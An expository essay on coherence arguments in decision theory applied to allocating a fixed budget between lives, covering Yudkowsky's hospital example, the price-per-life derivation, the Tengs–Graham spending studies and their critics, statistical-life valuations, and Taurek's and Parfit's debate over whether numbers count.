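# Maximising lives saved, weighting lives by age or identity, and what coherence requires

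## Coherence and choices between lives

Decision theory is the study of how to choose well, given what one wants and believes. Part of it concerns coherence, which is whether a person's preferences fit together, regardless of whether they are good. A coherence argument is an argument that preferences lacking some consistency property lead to choices that are worse by the chooser's own standards. Textbook examples tend to involve bets or small sums of money, but the same reasoning applies to a hospital that cannot save everyone on a fixed budget. One well-known coherence argument concludes that anyone who saves as many lives as possible on a fixed budget must act as if every life had the same price. The goal of saving as many lives as possible is an unproven premise of that argument, and a person who would save one child ahead of several people in their eighties has a different goal.

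### The hospital administrator

The argument begins with a case from social psychology. Robert directs health care management at a major hospital. Johnny, a five-year-old, is very ill and needs a liver transplant, which will cost the hospital $1,000,000 because local donors are scarce. Robert can pay for the transplant or spend the money on other hospital needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries to recruit talented doctors.

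Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, used the case to study sacred values, which a community treats as infinitely important and so refuses to compare with ordinary goods such as money. They called a choice between a sacred value and an ordinary one a taboo trade-off, and a choice between two sacred values a tragic trade-off. They predicted that observers would condemn someone who thought for a long time about a taboo trade-off, even if he eventually did what most people consider right, but would respect someone who thought for a long time about a tragic one.

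The study had 228 participants, whom the paper does not describe further. Each read one of eight versions of Robert's story. In half of the versions, Robert chose between Johnny and the million dollars. In the other half, there was only one liver, and he chose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old. The researchers also varied whether Robert decided easily and quickly or with great difficulty after much thought, and whether he saved Johnny. Participants then rated the decision and their own feelings about it on seven-point scales, such as bad or good, fair or unfair, and disgusting or not. The researchers combined several of these ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

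| Mean outrage | Saved Johnny | Did not save Johnny | Quick, easy decision | Slow, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny or the money | 2.45 | 5.41 | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny or another boy | 3.72 | 3.81 | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants were angriest when Robert kept the money for the hospital's other needs. The version in which he did so after long thought scored 5.71, the highest of the eight, and the version in which he saved Johnny at once scored 1.51, the lowest. Participants also thought worse of Robert when he paid for the liver after a long struggle than when he paid without hesitating. When two boys needed the same liver, however, they thought better of him if he took his time. Because the versions always paired speed with ease, the results cannot show whether participants minded the hours Robert spent or the fact that he found the choice hard.

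Tetlock and colleagues also asked participants whether they would volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donations. Those who had read about the money were more willing than those who had read about the two boys (4.88 against 4.06 on a seven-point scale). The researchers interpreted this as a wish to feel morally clean again after thinking about such a thing, but they acknowledged that the story might simply have made people more aware of how much help desperately ill patients need.

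The anger is common but not universal. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, students from campus political groups judged the buying and selling of votes, body organs and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists reacted with outrage, but the libertarians, of whom there were only twelve, hardly reacted at all.

### Why refusing to compare leaves the choice in place

The anger has a reasonable idea behind it. Tetlock and colleagues traced it to the duties that come with a role. Most people think that someone who puts a price on a friendship or a child has stopped being a proper friend or parent. Robert's role is different because he holds a budget that all of the hospital's patients depend on. If he spends a million dollars on one of them, he cannot spend it on the rest.

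Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, pointed out that better equipment for Robert's hospital should also save lives. (He set aside doctors' salaries because any talented doctor Robert hires is lost to another hospital.) In his illustrative list of Robert's options, spending $10,000 to train nurses in hygiene when they insert central lines, the tubes that carry drugs into a large vein, saves an expected 100 lives. If Robert bought the liver on principle and this used up the money for something like that training, he would have let a hundred people die without considering them.

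Participants read about equipment and salaries, but not about the patients whom the equipment would keep alive. If the story had mentioned those patients, Robert would have faced a tragic trade-off between one life and others. Participants approved of careful thought about tragic trade-offs, so they might have approved of it here too. This is a guess, because the experiment had no such version. *Attending to Moral Values*, by Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, describes later work by Tetlock that gives the guess some support. Among people who firmly opposed any market in body organs, 40% changed their minds after learning that sales would be allowed only where they saved lives that would otherwise be lost, and that the poor would get help to buy organs and protection from having to sell their own. They received both reassurances together, so the saved lives may not fully explain the change.

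Iliev and colleagues explain why giving a child's life infinite value offers so little guidance. A parent who gave infinite value to a child's safety would have to break into a closed pharmacy to get a thermometer, even if it meant prison, if there was any chance that the child had a fever. A parent with two children in danger, each of infinite value, would have no reason to choose one over the other. On the simplest way of adding infinities, the parent would not even have a reason to save both children instead of one, since infinity plus infinity is still infinity.

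Refusing to compare has one advantage for the person deciding. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, proposed that sacred values can make decisions easier, because people who rule out a trade-off in advance have nothing left to weigh. It does not help the patients who needed the equipment. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, argued that people have to defer less to sacred values as the stakes rise, because they cannot commit unlimited resources to every sacred cause. They called shadow pricing inevitable. A shadow price is the price that someone's choices imply, whether or not anyone states it.

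So Robert will favour some patients over others whatever he does. The next question is whether his choices could be wrong in a way that even he would have to admit. Decision theorists have a few terms for this kind of error.

### Preferences and the lost penny

An agent is anyone or anything that makes choices. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a reference page that accompanies Yudkowsky's essay, defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers A to B if it chooses A when both are on offer. A preference ordering is a ranking of all the options from best to worst, with ties allowed.

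Such a ranking requires transitivity, which means that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It also requires completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or considers them exactly equal in value. A doctor who cannot say whether it is better to save two children or nine pensioners may lack a complete ranking. If the doctor considered the two options exactly equal, and each extra life saved counted for something, adding a tenth pensioner would make saving the pensioners the better option. A doctor who is just as torn after the tenth is added did not consider the original options equal, so the ranking is incomplete.

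A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers and equal numbers for ties. If an agent has a preference ordering over finitely many options, a utility function always exists, because we can assign 1 to the worst option, 2 to the next worst, and so on. The numbers only represent the agent's preferences, so doubling all of them would not change any choice.

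An exchange rate is the number of lives in one group that an agent treats as equal to one life in another. An administrator who treats one ten-year-old as equal to five seventy-year-olds has an exchange rate of five.

Finally, a choice is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Coherence arguments rely on this notion because a critic can show, without bringing in any values of their own, that the agent has given something up and received nothing for it.

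Yudkowsky's first example of a dominated choice involves pizza. Suppose someone prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Transitivity fails, because the first two preferences call for onion over mushroom and this person has it the other way round. No utility function fits either. It would have to satisfy

u(onion) > u(pineapple) > u(mushroom) > u(onion),

and then the number for onion would be greater than itself. One could shrug at this, since nobody is obliged to have numbers for pizza toppings. The example therefore goes on to a series of trades:

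1. The person is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays one penny to have pineapple instead.
2. Before the pineapple slice arrives, someone offers onion in its place at no charge. The person prefers onion and accepts.
3. Someone then offers mushroom in place of the onion, again at no charge. The person prefers mushroom and accepts.

The person now has the mushroom slice they started with and one penny less. Refusing every trade would have left them with the same slice and the penny, so the series of trades was dominated.

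The example assumes that the person cares about the penny and prefers pineapple to mushroom strongly enough to pay it. Yudkowsky says in footnotes that the penny can stand for the time spent moving slices around, and that anyone who finds the preference too weak can substitute a stronger one, such as the wish not to have one's house burn down. The example also assumes that the person takes each offer as it comes, since someone who foresaw all three could refuse the first and lose nothing. The loop is an argument only for transitivity, so it does not apply to a person who leaves some options unranked and declines to swap between them.

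Even where the loop works, it doesn't settle which ranking to hold. Three toppings can be ranked in six ways without ties, or thirteen if ties are allowed, and every one of these rankings avoids the loss, so the argument doesn't favour any topping. The same is true of patients. An administrator whose preferences run in a circle may move money around until fewer people survive than at the start, and one can object to that waste on grounds of coherence without taking a view about which patients matter more.

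### Where the argument comes from

Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence, wrote the essay for Arbital, a website of explanations on mathematics and AI. Writers on those subjects often describe a good decision-maker as one that maximises expected utility. For each option, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. The essay opens with a sceptic asking why a formalism's popularity among academics should affect how a machine behaves.

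Arbital suggests that whatever process makes an AI system very capable will probably also have removed the dominated, or self-defeating, choices that people could spot, such as paying to go in circles. The system will then look to human observers as if it had a consistent utility function and consistent probabilities, whatever is going on inside it. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve, but replies that if a powerful machine still goes in circles in some subtle way, people may not be able to see it. This makes the claim safer but also weaker, since it then describes what observers can detect more than how the machine works.

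In a footnote, he calls the demonstrations "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", and in the conclusion he refers readers to the professional theorems for proofs. He also says he does not know how to reduce one of the most important of these, Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, to a simple demonstration. The best-known theorem on Arbital's list, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derives expected utility from completeness, transitivity and two further conditions on gambles. It assumes those conditions, and philosophers dispute whether any theorem shows that agents who violate them must make dominated choices.

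Yudkowsky also overstates the psychological finding a little. He reports that most subjects got angry at Robert for even considering the question, but Tetlock and colleagues found that participants were, on average, fairly calm when Robert considered it and then paid for the liver.

None of this undermines the hospital example, which rests on its own assumptions. Yudkowsky supposes that Robert does not value money in itself and has only the lives-saved goal, which is to save as many lives as possible, counting each equally. From this he concludes that Robert's purchases must fit a single price per life. He acknowledges that logic does not supply the goal. He says a good person might value a ten-year-old's life five times as much as a seventy-year-old's, and a Robert with those values would sometimes choose to save fewer people. May the argument assume the lives-saved goal? If Robert drops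 it, what can coherence still require of him?

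## How saving the most lives leads to one price per life

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky argues that if Robert has a fixed budget and his only goal is to save as many lives as possible, a single price per life must fit all his decisions. He must have bought everything that saved lives for less than this price and refused everything that cost more per life. The single-price test checks whether such a price exists.

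### Three purchases and a million dollars

Yudkowsky gives Robert $100 million and a long list of options, and names three of them. If the budget were $1 million and those three were the only options, anyone could work out the choice by hand.

| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene training for nurses | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
| Dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | $33,333 |
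| Liver for Johnny | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

The liver would take the whole budget, so Robert can either buy it and save one life or buy the other two options and save 103. He chooses the other two. Any price per life from $33,333 to $1,000,000 fits this choice. The lower limit comes from the machine he bought, and the upper limit from the liver he refused.

If he had bought the liver instead, he would have paid $1,000,000 to save one life while refusing to save others at $100 each. No single price per life fits both choices, because it would have to be at least $1,000,000 and at most $100. He would have failed the test, and 102 more people would have died.

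The price doesn't measure how much Robert values Johnny. If the hospital gave Robert another $110,000, he would buy all three options and any price from $1,000,000 upwards would fit his choices, but he would value Johnny as much as before.

The figure of 100 lives saved by the training is an average over the possible results, so strictly speaking Robert maximises the expected number of lives saved. Adding up the lives also assumes that each project saves different people. If a new type of tube prevented the same infections as the training, the two together would save fewer people than the sum of their separate figures, and the cost per life of each would depend on whether Robert had already bought the other.

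### The cut-off and the budget multiplier

In the general case, project i costs cᵢ and saves nᵢ lives if Robert funds it in full. Let xᵢ be the share of it that he funds and B his budget. With Σ meaning "add up over all projects", his problem is to

maximise Σ nᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ cᵢxᵢ ≤ B and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

Letting xᵢ be a fraction assumes that half the money for a project saves half the lives.

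Suppose Robert has funded a project that saves lives at $50,000 each, while another that saves them at $20,000 each still has room for more money. Moving $100,000 from the first to the second would save five people instead of two. As long as he can make a swap like this, he has not saved as many people as possible. When no such swap is left, nothing he has funded costs more per life than anything he could still expand, so at least one price per life can serve as a cut-off between the two.

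The usual method for problems with a constraint, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, gives the same cut-off and also explains what the number means. It charges Robert λ lives for every dollar he spends, and he then maximises

Σ nᵢxᵢ − λ(Σ cᵢxᵢ − B) = λB + Σ (nᵢ − λcᵢ)xᵢ.

The term λB is the same whatever he chooses, so he can judge each project separately. He funds a project in full if nᵢ is greater than λcᵢ, spends nothing on it if nᵢ is smaller, and can fund any share of it if the two are equal. In other words, he funds a project when its cost per life, cᵢ/nᵢ, is below 1/λ. The right λ is the one at which these purchases just use up the budget. This λ, the budget multiplier, is the number of lives that one more dollar would save, and 1/λ is the price per life.

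If Robert could buy fractions of the three options above, he would spend his last $890,000 on 89% of a liver transplant. One more dollar would then save a millionth of a life, so the price per life would be exactly $1,000,000. In practice, 89% of the money for an operation saves nobody, so the $890,000 stays unspent until another option is added, and his choices only narrow the price to a range.

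The derivation never gives money a value of its own. A dollar matters to Robert because of its opportunity cost, or what it could have done elsewhere, which is the same for every dollar because he can spend any of them on anything. He also doesn't need to have a price in mind. Yudkowsky imagines a Robert who finds it taboo to price a life and rearranges his purchases until he can't see how to save anyone else. If he ends up accepting every option below $500,000 a life and rejecting every option above $600,000, with none in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well.

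An administrator can pass the test and still do badly, because it detects misspent money but not unspent money. If Robert bought only the hygiene training and left $990,000 in the bank, any price between $100 and $33,333 would fit, yet three people who needed dialysis would have died for no reason. But if one price fits and Robert has spent the whole budget, no other plan can save more people, because any change would replace lives saved at or below that price with lives that cost at least that much to save.

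### Projects that Robert cannot divide

Real projects often can't be funded in part, and then a maximiser may not follow a single cut-off price per life. Yudkowsky mentions an option that would save 100,000 lives for $200 million, or $2,000 each, which Robert has to refuse because he has only $100 million. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Robert has made all his best purchases and has $4,000,000 left. He can save 8 people for exactly that sum, while another project would save 15 people for $5,000,000. A perfect maximiser buys the 8 lives at $500,000 each and refuses the 15 at about $333,333 each. No single price fits both decisions, so he fails the test even though he has saved as many lives as he could.

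Yudkowsky answers that Robert still behaves like someone who values a life at $500,000 and buys the best options he can afford. This is true in Yudkowsky's example, but not in general. Suppose one of Robert's earlier purchases saved 5 lives for $1,000,000. If he cancelled it, he would have $5,000,000 and could save the 15, which is better than saving the 5 and the 8. The best plan is now to pass up lives at $200,000 each and save others at $333,333 each. One could still say that Robert values lives very highly and has run out of money, but any high enough value per life fits that description, so it no longer identifies a price.

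The damage is limited. Suppose Robert funds projects in order of cost per life saved, starting with the lowest, and stops at the first one he cannot afford. His plan falls short of the best possible one by fewer lives than that project would have saved, because even if he could buy part of it, he could do no better than spend his remaining money on that part. The single price is therefore a close approximation for a hospital that makes hundreds of small purchases, but it may be a poor guide for one with a handful of very large projects.

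### Tengs and Graham on American spending

The best-known attempt to compare real spending with this standard came from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) gathered published economic analyses of 587 ways to reduce the risk of premature death in the United States and divided the net cost of each by the life-years it saved. A life-year is one year of life gained by one person, so preventing the death of a 45-year-old who then lives to 80 saves 35 life-years. The median cost was $42,000 per life-year, but some measures saved more money than they cost, and others cost more than $10 billion per life-year.

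This spread does not prove that anyone wasted money, since a list of options can include terrible ones that nobody takes. Robert's own list runs from $100 to $1,000,000 a life. Finding waste requires knowing what people bought. Tammy Tengs and John Graham, the centre's director, studied this in a 1996 chapter, *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving*. They kept the 185 interventions for which they had national figures and asked experts what share of the people who could benefit from each one received it. They then compared the number of life-years the money was saving with the number it could have saved if spent on the cheapest life-years first.

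Tengs set out the results for general readers in a report for the National Center for Policy Analysis (NCPA), a think tank. The 185 interventions cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 life-years. The same money would have saved 1,230,000 life-years if spent in the best way. The chapter put the difference at 60,200 lives a year. It also calculated that the country could have saved as many lives as it did for $31.1 billion less. That is more than the $21.4 billion spent, which is possible only because some measures, such as advising pregnant women to stop smoking, save more money than they cost.

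The best plan funded everything that cost less than about $600,000 per life-year and nothing that cost more. This cut-off is the 1/λ of the derivation, with life-years in place of lives. Actual spending averaged about $36,000 per life-year, but the cost varied widely between programmes. By Tengs's figures, the country spent $2.8 million a year to control radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, at $5.4 million per life-year, while a fifth of black newborns did not get a sickle cell screening test that cost $236 per life-year. Moving $45,000 from emission control to screening would have gained 192 life-years.

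The NCPA report also contains a smaller exercise with ten interventions, on which the country was spending about $210 million a year. Tengs kept that total fixed and changed the order in which the interventions received funding.

| Who or what gets the money first | Life-years saved |
|---|---|
| Actual pattern | 7,645 |
| Programmes that affect the most people | 8,999 |
| Programmes with the largest total effect | 8,357 |
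| Programmes with the smallest total cost | 8,367 |
| Programmes with the lowest cost per life-year | 9,325 |

Ranking by cost per life-year maximises life-years, so the last row was bound to do well. The data let us measure the gap between actual spending and the best plan, which is 22%.

### Objections to the Harvard figures

Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, argued that part of this money was not being spent, so it could not be moved to other programmes. Ninety of the 185 interventions were controls on toxic substances that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would be responsible for, and the agency had put only eleven of them into effect. Yet Tengs told the Senate that she and Graham had assumed zero use for only 20 of the 185. They must therefore have assumed some compliance with at least 59 controls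 that the EPA never put into effect.

Tengs replied in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* (2002) that the estimates of use came from the experts, who believed that some firms had adopted such controls voluntarily. Heinzerling objected in *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002) that Tengs still had not revealed which rules these were or why the experts thought firms would spend millions of dollars per life without being told to. Heinzerling has the better argument, because nobody can check an estimate without knowing what it covers.

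If Tengs and Graham's other figures are right, imaginary spending could explain some of the gain but not all of it. Tengs reports that all 139 government regulations in the data cost $4.11 billion, about a fifth of the $21.4 billion total. Even if none of that money was really spent, about four fifths of the total would remain. Because the best plan buys the cheapest life-years first, that would buy at least four fifths of the maximum, or roughly 990,000 life-years, which is still far above 592,000.

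Those other figures have problems too, because Heinzerling found the same measure listed several times with different costs. Arsenic controls at glass plants appeared once at $2.3 million per life-year and once at $51 million. If the calculation moved money from the second entry to the first, the gain it recorded came only from replacing one analyst's estimate with another's. The phosphorus plants appeared five times. She could not tell how much the duplicates affected the total.

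Her claims about how people used the study were well supported. Graham called the lost lives "statistical murder", and politicians and scholars repeated the figure of 60,000 as if government regulation had caused the deaths. But more than half of the possible gain was in medicine, and only about 5% in the control of toxic substances. Tengs herself told the Senate that the two papers had not analysed the output of the regulatory system.

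Heinzerling's remaining objections concern the study's goal. The study counted life-years, so it favoured the young over the old. It reduced future benefits by 5% for each year of delay, so a year of life 42 years from now counts as about an eighth of a year. It also left out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems. The single-price test can show waste only when it counts everything the spender wants. A government that cares about asthma and rivers as well as deaths can reasonably pay more per life-year for clean air than for motorcycle helmets. It would fail a test based on deaths alone, even though it wasted nothing it cares about.

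The comparison with Robert also fails because he controls one budget, while Tengs added together the spending of governments, companies and private citizens. A phosphorus company pays for its filters out of its own revenue and has no say over the screening of newborns. Each spender could pass the single-price test on its own budget while the country as a whole failed it. The figures can show that a different pattern of spending would save more people, but not that anyone's preferences are incoherent. Those extra lives can be saved only if someone has the power to move the money.

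### Official values of a statistical life

Governments also state a price openly, called the value of a statistical life. It is the total a group of people would pay for a small reduction in risk that prevents one death among them. In the EPA's example, each of 100,000 people is willing to pay $100 to reduce their risk of dying so that, on average, one fewer of them dies over the next year. Together they would pay $10 million, which is the value of one statistical life. The agency stresses that this is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

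Robert starts with a fixed budget, and his price per life depends on what that budget can buy. An agency that writes safety rules usually has no such budget, because companies and their customers bear most of the cost. It starts with a price per life and approves rules that save lives for less, and these approvals determine total spending. If every agency used the same price and approved every rule that cost less per life saved and none that cost more, their combined decisions would pass the single-price test, even though nobody had fixed the total.

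The two approaches need not agree on how much to spend. When Tengs wrote her report, economists valued a statistical life at $3 million to $7 million. She converted an example value of $5 million to a few hundred thousand dollars per life-year. The best use of the $21.4 billion had a cut-off of $600,000 per life-year, so if the country had spent its money well, it should have spent less, by people's own valuation.

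The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million per life for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $13.7 million for 2024 and $9.1 million for 2012. It raises the figure with prices and real incomes, much as Robert's price rises when his budget grows. The Department of Health and Human Services also bases its values on what people are willing to pay. HHS (2026) takes them from a review of earlier studies and updates them from 2013 to 2025. The EPA's figure was roughly $11.7 million, according to The Daily Beast. Part of the difference between the EPA's figure and the Department of Transportation's may come from using different years' dollars. Any remaining difference would mean one agency could reject a rule that the other would approve at the same cost per life.

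In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine-particle and ozone pollution in its economic analysis of a rule on combustion turbines. The agency said its earlier estimates were too uncertain, ABC News (2026) reported, and that it would keep quantifying emissions but not put a dollar value on their effects until it trusted its models enough. Lee Zeldin, the agency's head, said it would still consider lives saved when setting pollution limits. But W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method more than four decades ago, told Carrier Management (2026) that giving expected lives saved a value of zero was "unprecedented". The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026) also described the change as a break with a consensus that had lasted for decades under presidents of both parties.

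The change affects a large part of federal regulation. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, point out that preventing deaths from these two pollutants has accounted for most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades. When the EPA tightened its limit on fine particles in 2024, it estimated that the new limit would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent in 2032. Hubbell has a stake in the dispute, since he led the team that built the EPA's software for such estimates, but he and Krupnick make a strong case that the agency is being inconsistent. It had long published ranges alongside its best estimates of benefits. Its new analysis drops the uncertain benefits but keeps the costs, which are also uncertain, and spends only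 six lines on that uncertainty.

In a table that compares dollars with dollars, leaving out the value of lives saved has the same effect as setting it to zero. An official who reads the table may still give weight to the missing deaths, as Zeldin says the agency will, and the law often prevents an agency from basing its decision on the comparison. Every rule that the EPA adopts or rejects will still imply something about the price of a life. But if its analysis gives emissions and costs without an estimate of deaths, outsiders cannot work out that price from the document, and they will find it harder to notice if the agency pays far more for a life under one rule than under another.

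The Consumer Product Safety Commission, a smaller agency, returned to a single price per life the following month. In 2024, it had adopted guidance that valued the life of anyone under 18 at twice the adult figure, or up to about $26 million, according to PolicyRisk. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew the guidance effective February 24, citing weak evidence, conflict with other federal guidance, the risk of lawsuits and the appearance of inflating benefits to justify rules it wanted. Under the withdrawn guidance, a rule that protected children could cost twice as much per life as one that protected adults and still pass. No single price per life would have fitted those decisions, even though the commission would have been applying the same rule each time.

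## Whether the number of lives saved can be the basic goal

The hospital argument would work equally well for an administrator who wanted to save as many left-handed people as possible, because the proof requires only a total that each purchase adds to. So even if the proof is sound, it does not support the goal of saving the most lives. Yudkowsky does not claim otherwise in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, and says that many people would see sacrificing five grandparents for one ten-year-old as "entirely consistent with valuing human life in general".

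He attributes the idea of valuing all lives equally to utilitarianism, which he describes as a separate philosophy. He uses that name for both the view that all human lives have equal value and the view that all quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) do. A QALY is a year of life multiplied by a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how healthy the person is. Robert could not follow both views. If a child and an elderly man need the same drug, the first view treats them alike, but the second favours the child, who has more years to gain. Anyone who thinks that the number of lives is what ultimately matters has to say what they are counting, and defend their position against both the second view and people who think that numbers don't matter at all.

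### What counts as a life saved

Everyone a hospital saves dies later, so saving a life means postponing a death. On Robert's list, a dialysis machine saves three lives. Patients whose kidneys have failed usually need dialysis about three times a week and would die within weeks without it. If every postponed death counts as a life saved, treating one patient for a year saves more than 150 lives.

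The list presumably counts patients instead, which seems sensible for a machine but gives the wrong answer in other cases. Suppose paramedics revive a man after a cardiac arrest, then revive him four more times over the next ten years. Counting him once implies that the last four rescues achieved nothing, while counting him five times implies that the five rescues were worth as much as reviving five people who each went on to live for decades.

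One could instead count how many fewer people die within some period, but the result depends on the period. Over one week, dialysis does as much for a patient as a new kidney. Over 150 years, no treatment saves anyone now alive. Most people would choose a period in between, perhaps a year or five years, because they think delaying death by a few days is too little to count. But someone who reasons that way cares about how long people live and is using the number of lives saved as a rough measure of it.

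Hammitt, Morfeld and colleagues (2020) point out in *Premature Deaths, Statistical Lives, and Years of Life Lost* that mortality data alone, however complete, cannot show how many deaths exposure to pollution has brought forward. The same data could result from everyone exposed dying a little early, or from a few people dying much earlier and most being unharmed.

Suppose, for example, that four people would die at 70, 71, 72 and 73 in clean air, and that in polluted air the records show deaths at 69, 70, 71 and 72. The pollution may have taken one year from each person, or the person who would have reached 73 may have died at 69 while the other three lost nothing. The records are the same in both cases. Cleaning the air would save four lives in the first case and one in the second, but it would add four life-years in both.

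Researchers can therefore estimate the total years of life lost without knowing how many people lost them. Hammitt and colleagues add that not knowing this number does not affect economic valuations of cleaner air, although more information about individuals' risks could change the value. Those valuations start from small changes in many people's risks. The EPA also added up such changes to estimate how many deaths its fine-particle limit would prevent, rather than counting identifiable people who would otherwise die young.

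The theorem still holds despite this, because any fixed way of counting gives a total to maximise, though the price per life depends on which way is used. The count is also clear in a single emergency where everyone in danger will die today without help and can expect a normal life with it. The best-known objection to counting lives is about this kind of emergency.

### Taurek's case against counting

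In *Should the Numbers Count?*, John Taurek (1977) denied that the larger number of people has any special claim to be saved. He imagined someone who owns a supply of a life-saving drug. David needs all of it to survive, while five other people need only a fifth of it each. All six are strangers to the owner. Most people would give the drug to the five. Taurek thought the owner had no duty to do so, and said he himself would flip a coin, which would give each of the six an equal chance. Philosophers often credit him with the principle that everyone must have an equal chance of rescue, but Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, argue that his position was weaker. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* points out that his view allows a coin toss however large the other group is, even between David and five million people.

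Taurek's central thought was that a loss is always a loss to somebody. David would lose his life, and so would each of the five, but nobody would lose five lives. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, describes this as a contrast between losses *to* people, which do not sum, and losses *of* people, which we could sum only by treating people like objects (though Sanders concludes that the numbers are always relevant). For similar reasons, Taurek said he could not make sense of the claim that one outcome is simply worse than another, rather than worse for someone. *A new Taurek problem* lists this among the beliefs that led him to favour flipping a coin, along with his wish to show equal respect to each person.

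Taurek also argued that if David owned the drug, he would do nothing wrong by taking it himself. He reasoned that if David has no duty to save the five, neither does anyone else.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that David is permitted to save himself, not just anyone. He tested the argument on a choice between one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. Most people think the second stranger could refuse to give up his arm to save the first. If his permission carried over to bystanders, a bystander who could save either without losing anything would also be free to save the arm and let the other man die, which few people believe. Parfit gave a similar answer to Taurek's point that we may save a friend ahead of five strangers. Losing someone we love would be terrible for us, but that reason does not apply to a rescuer who knows none of the six.

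Parfit also rejected the claim that suffering does not add up. Taurek had said that many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine. Parfit agreed, but replied that the claim at issue was that many headaches could together be as bad as a migraine. People make this kind of judgement about their own lives when they decide that fifty headaches would be worse than one migraine. Parfit saw no reason why it should stop making sense when the headaches are spread across fifty people, although he allowed that all such comparisons are rough.

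This part of the reply shows that we can add up losses across people, but a critic can accept that and still deny that the sum should decide what we do. Parfit himself left room for this view. Someone might think that we should spare one person agony before sparing any number of people a minor pain, because the most urgent claims do not always correspond to the worst outcomes. Someone who thinks this could still save the greater number when everyone faces the same harm. Counting the people who would die therefore does not commit anyone to the view that enough headaches outweigh a death.

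Taurek also argued from fairness. If all six people help pay for a rescue service whose policy is to save the larger group, David pays for a service that never helps him, so Taurek proposed that the rescuers flip a coin. Parfit replied that making David pay would be just as unfair if he stood to lose only his umbrella, and nobody would flip a coin between an umbrella and five lives. Parfit proposed instead that the five pay David's share.

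Taurek and Parfit each claimed that equality supported their own view. Taurek thought that saving the larger group fails to show equal concern for each person. Parfit answered, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Equality favours neither view, because tossing a coin gives all six people equal chances, counting gives them equal weight, and neither method treats David worse because of who he is.

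### Adding one more person

Frances Kamm, in *Morality, Mortality* (1993), and T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), tried to justify saving the greater number without adding together different people's losses. Suppose we can save either Ann or Ben. Their claims are equal, so a coin toss is fair. Now suppose Carol is also in danger, and saving Ben would save her too. If we still toss the coin, we do what we would have done if Carol had not been there, and she can complain that we have given her life no weight. According to this tie-breaking argument, we can give it weight only by letting her claim break the tie, and so saving Ben and Carol.

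Michael Otsuka objected in *Scanlon and the Claims of the Many versus the One* (2000) that the argument adds claims together after all. Ann's claim is as strong as Ben's and as strong as Carol's, so it is outweighed only when Ben's and Carol's claims are combined. This is a serious problem for Scanlon, whose theory tests moral principles by individuals' objections and does not let people combine them. But it does not show that numbers are irrelevant, because someone who is willing to combine claims, as Parfit was, can accept the criticism and still save the larger group.

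Kamm gave another argument, which concerns the value of outcomes:

1. Saving Ann is exactly as good as saving Ben. This follows from anonymity, the requirement that swapping who receives a benefit leaves the value of the outcome unchanged.
2. Saving Ben and Carol is better than saving only Ben. This follows from the Pareto principle, by which an option that is better for someone and worse for no one is better.
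3. Saving Ben and Carol is therefore better than saving Ann.

Someone who agrees with Taurek has to reject a step, most naturally the first. They can say that saving Ann is neither better nor worse than saving Ben, but not exactly equal to it either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the options in such cases may be incommensurable.

Taurek's ranking in his own example is also incomplete, like that of the doctor torn between two children and nine pensioners. He held that saving the five is no better than saving David, and nobody thinks he believed it was worse. If a sixth person joins the larger group, saving all six is better than saving only the original five, because David dies in both cases and the sixth person is saved. Yet Taurek would still be willing to flip a coin between David and the six. If saving David were exactly as good as saving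 the five, saving the six would be better than saving David and there would be no reason to flip a coin, so "neither better nor worse" cannot mean "equal" here.

Course notes from Pomona College present the problem as arithmetic, in which the second person must be worth nothing if saving two people is worth the same as saving one. The notes also give a reply Taurek might make, which is that people are not like other things, and we should not expect addition to work because we cannot add their value together.

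Philosophers disagree about whether Taurek must also give up transitivity. The example above contains only one preference, for saving six over saving five, so it has no chain of preferences that could violate transitivity. Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, argues that Taurek still cannot keep transitivity for "better than", while others insist that he can. Muñoz thinks Taurek's view can survive without it if the value of an outcome depends on the context of the choice or has several dimensions.

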